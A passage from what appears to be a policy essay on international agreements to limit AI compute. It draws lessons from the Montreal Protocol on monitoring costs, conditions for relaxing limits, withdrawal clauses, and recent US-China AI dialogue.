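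Compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the model. After two years the same country could therefore catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example this happens after 18.9 months, while Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works.

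Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, and they depend on assumptions about what each government values. The mechanism is more useful than the dates because it suggests an argument for national compute budgets that Gan does not make. The time to respond shrinks because the pause stops AI development but lets the stock of chips grow. If the two countries also froze their computing capacity, chip growth would no longer make cheating faster, although secret improvements in algorithms still could.

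An equal split of compute might persuade China to sign, but it would also make the agreement harder to keep. In the model, if the country behind has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### When to relax the limits, and who decides

The CFC limits fell to zero and stayed there, but most people who propose compute limits expect governments to relax them eventually, once AI is safer. Finke looked at eight sets of international agreements, including nuclear, naval and climate treaties, and found that none included conditions for ending its restrictions once they had achieved their purpose. He then rated several such conditions that a compute agreement could use.

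| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke thinks it matters most that a condition tracks the risk. This favours the last row, but nobody knows how to define "enough" progress. He therefore recommends an immediate five-year compute limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The members would have to approve those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

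Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments did research first and agreed on limits later. He reverses the order because AI moves too fast for governments to wait. He is right about the speed, but under the five-year term, a country that wants the limit to end only has to refuse to agree. Under the Montreal Protocol, the existing limits stay in force when talks fail. Barrett criticised the Kyoto Protocol's five-year targets because companies will not change long-term investments to meet a short-lived rule. This matters less for compute, since chips wear out much sooner than power stations. But as Finke admits, developers who expected the limit to end could prepare for that date.

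Plan A is vaguer about who decides. Its critics object that it leaves disputes over the use of compute to bargaining between governments. In the scenario, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" judges whether a training method is safe. A government that disagreed would have few options between arguing and disabling its rival's compute, which could wreck both economies. Critics add that experts could argue for months about whether an AI project is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

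The ozone parties set their rules before they faced the hardest decisions, and rules matter most when members disagree. A compute agreement could at least borrow the division of work between the ozone panels and the parties. Experts would report on the risk at fixed intervals, governments would decide, and the existing limit would stay in force until they did.

### Leaving the agreement

A country can leave the Montreal Protocol with a year's notice, starting four years after it takes on its first limits, but according to Finke, none has. Countries have withdrawn from other agreements in his survey. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

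Few countries had much to gain by leaving the ozone treaty once substitutes were available, and a country that left would have faced the trade ban. There could be more to gain by leaving a compute agreement, because a country that left could use all its chips to train a model that the others were not allowed to build. The missile treaty is therefore more worrying as a precedent than the ozone record is reassuring.

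Finke would allow members to withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances, mainly if a country outside the agreement started to catch up, and only with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider finished one. A longer notice period would be safer between rivals inside the agreement, because it would give the others more warning if one of them planned to leave. He would drop the withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier AI had joined.

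### Talks between the United States and China

Diplomacy on AI is still at an early stage. The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This is a more limited aim than reaching an agreement, but it may be easier to defend at home.

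Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that key groups might not take up the idea of pacing AI until the US or Chinese government made it a priority. At the meeting, the two presidents agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

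The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen later that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not say what these would be. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit either country's compute.

This is closer to the Vienna Convention than to the Montreal Protocol, since the two sides have promised to share information but have not agreed to any restrictions. But they have some groundwork to build on. Researchers from Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre. They have also produced three reports on what each side means by common AI terms. Negotiators would need to know this before they could write a definition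 as exact as the Montreal Protocol's definition of production.
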